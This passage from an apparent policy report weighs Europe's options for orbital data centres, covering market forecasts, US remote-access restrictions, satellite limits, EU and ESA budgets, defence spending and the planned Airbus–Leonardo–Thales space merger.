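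Defence ministries are the most likely buyers. *The Case for In-Orbit Compute* (2025), which argues for using government purchases to start the market, forecasts $3.8 billion by 2035, mainly from defence and sovereign demand, or more than $20 billion if launch prices fall below $200 per kilogram and the giant cloud companies join in. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from a national-security institute at the University of Virginia, similarly argues that orbit's strategic value may justify the expense, though it is unlikely to match the ground on cost soon.

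The consultancy Analysys Mason expects data traffic related to orbital data centres to reach 379 petabytes by 2035 (Taylor, 2026, *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer*). If that is an annual figure, it averages about 96 Gbps, which a single Starlink laser link could carry. That much traffic could support a valuable text-based AI service but would leave little room for moving large datasets into orbit.

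People who want large data centres in orbit call in-orbit processing a stepping stone. Supporters can fairly say that it gives companies experience and shows who will pay. But the computers are so small that Europe could succeed at this and be no closer to knowing whether a server rack can run continuously in orbit. Learning that would require a separate high-power test, which the workshop's call for small demonstrators could include.

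### Buying from others and building on the ground

The Commission backs the ground-based half of this course with its gigafactory fund from 2025 and the cloud law it proposed on 3 June 2026. European cloud companies such as OVHcloud would benefit directly. *Special Compute Zones*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes designated areas where data centres could be built faster still.

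Buying orbital capacity has no named European backer, perhaps because nobody can buy it in quantity yet. This option would need no public programme. If Starmind worked and its prices were good, European companies could become customers, as they did with American cloud services, and avoid paying for a failed design.

They would also accept that Washington could cut them off. The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (August 2026) pointed to the Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January. The bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to American computing technology, so the US could restrict chip rentals as well as sales. *European Tech Leaders Flag Reliance on Foreign Chipsets* (Russell, 2026) reported similar worries about hardware at a space industry conference in Bremen in November.

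The bill is a good reason not to run a hospital or a ministry on rented satellites. It is a weaker reason not to rent them for bulk translation, which can stop for a week without much harm. It does not directly threaten chips that a European company already owns and runs in Finland, although new chips would still need American approval.

In *Escape Velocity*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that many countries' AI strategies depend on data centres staying on the ground, where governments can tax them, regulate them or offer sites in exchange for access. He suggests that by 2031 Earth might no longer be the best place to build them. If he is right, Europe's new gigafactories would give it less bargaining power than it expects. They would still provide computing power, though, and most of the cost forecasts do not show data centres in orbit becoming cheaper than those on the ground that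 early.

### Staying out and pressing for limits

ESO, the Royal Astronomical Society and the International Astronomical Union objected to Starmind in 2026 because satellites spoil astronomical images, but none has asked Europe to stay out of orbital computing. Hainaut's proposed limit of 100,000 satellites would leave room for nearly 40,000 more after the communications constellations already planned. A one-gigawatt European data centre built from satellites like AI1 would need about 8,300, so Europe could in principle build one and still argue for the limit.

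Staying out completely would save money and make Europe's position look less self-interested. It might also leave Europe with little influence over technical standards, which is why ESPI wants European companies in the working groups that write them.

The Space Act is the nearest opportunity. Vale suggests widening its definitions of space-based data and of the companies that provide it, so that they clearly cover computing in orbit for people on the ground. This would cost almost nothing and would be useful whichever of the four courses Europe takes.

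A worldwide limit is much harder to agree on. The next World Radiocommunication Conference meets in Shanghai in 2027, and both China and the US plan very large constellations. In *Winning the Space Race Will Require a Diplomatic Victory at WRC-27*, Pearl (2026) urges Washington to use the conference to secure its lead in satellites. Neither government has much reason to accept a limit while it suspects the other of trying to get ahead. Protection for radio telescopes has a better chance of agreement, because neither side would have to give up its fleet.

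### Who could decide, and when?

| Decision | Who decides | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget for 2028–2034 | Member states unanimously, with Parliament's consent | Before January 2028 |
| New ESA programmes | Ministers of ESA's member states | Expected in 2028 |
| National space and defence budgets | National governments and parliaments | Every year |
| Merger of Airbus, Leonardo and Thales's space businesses | The companies and competition authorities | Companies' target for starting operations: 2027 |

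#### The EU budget

In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion, including €175 billion for the research programme Horizon Europe and €131 billion for defence and space. National leaders aimed to agree on the total by the end of 2026, but the new programmes cannot start before 2028.

ESPI wants orbital data centres to be one of Horizon Europe's "moonshots", large projects with a single ambitious goal. The Commission's list of possible moonshots already includes data sovereignty and the space economy, and orbital data centres could fit under either. Horizon could pay for research and a demonstration but hardly for a fleet, since even the lower cost estimate for one gigawatt is more than a quarter of the Commission's proposed seven-year budget for defence and space.

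#### ESA and national governments

In November 2025, ESA's members promised a record €22.1 billion over three years. They also widened the agency's role to include security and defence, as Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Buying Time Building Sovereignty* (2026) notes. Countries choose which optional programmes to join, and ESA awards contracts to each country's companies roughly in proportion to what that country pays. A large orbital data centre would therefore need backing from a few rich countries, each of which would expect its own companies to build part of it.

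Defence ministries can act sooner. Germany announced in September 2025 that it would spend €35 billion on military space by 2030, and two months later France added €4.2 billion for 2026–2030. Neither sum is for orbital data centres. But if Cisco and Thales Alenia Space want public money for a first capability in 2030, a defence contract is more likely to provide it in time than a moonshot that starts in 2028. Defence funding would push the project towards analysing military images, whatever its original purpose.

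#### The merger

Airbus, Leonardo and Thales signed their preliminary agreement in October 2025. Airbus would own 35% of the new company and the other two 32.5% each. The company would have about 25,000 employees and annual revenue of about €6.5 billion, three times that of Thales Alenia Space.

A company that size could more easily afford a 10 MW system. The €0.9 billion cost is about 14% of its annual revenue, compared with 42% for Thales Alenia Space alone. The new company's managers would have to decide whether Leonardo's military cloud and the partnership with Cisco should share satellites or compete for money. They may wait until the merger is complete to decide, which would make the 2030 date harder to meet. The merger might also leave governments with only one large European bidder in a tender for a European orbital data centre.

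#### Money beyond studies

ASCEND's €2 million funded a study, and ESA's contract with Edge is also for a study. The European Innovation Council has put €300 million into space technologies since 2021, but EU Space's account of the workshop mentions no public funding for orbital data centres apart from ASCEND. Public money has paid for hardware only in smaller projects. ESA supported AI-eXpress and the Φ-sat-2 satellite, which analyses its own images, and France is helping to fund CEOS2030. All three projects involve in-orbit processing, so European governments have in practice already begun the second course without deciding whether it should lead to the first.
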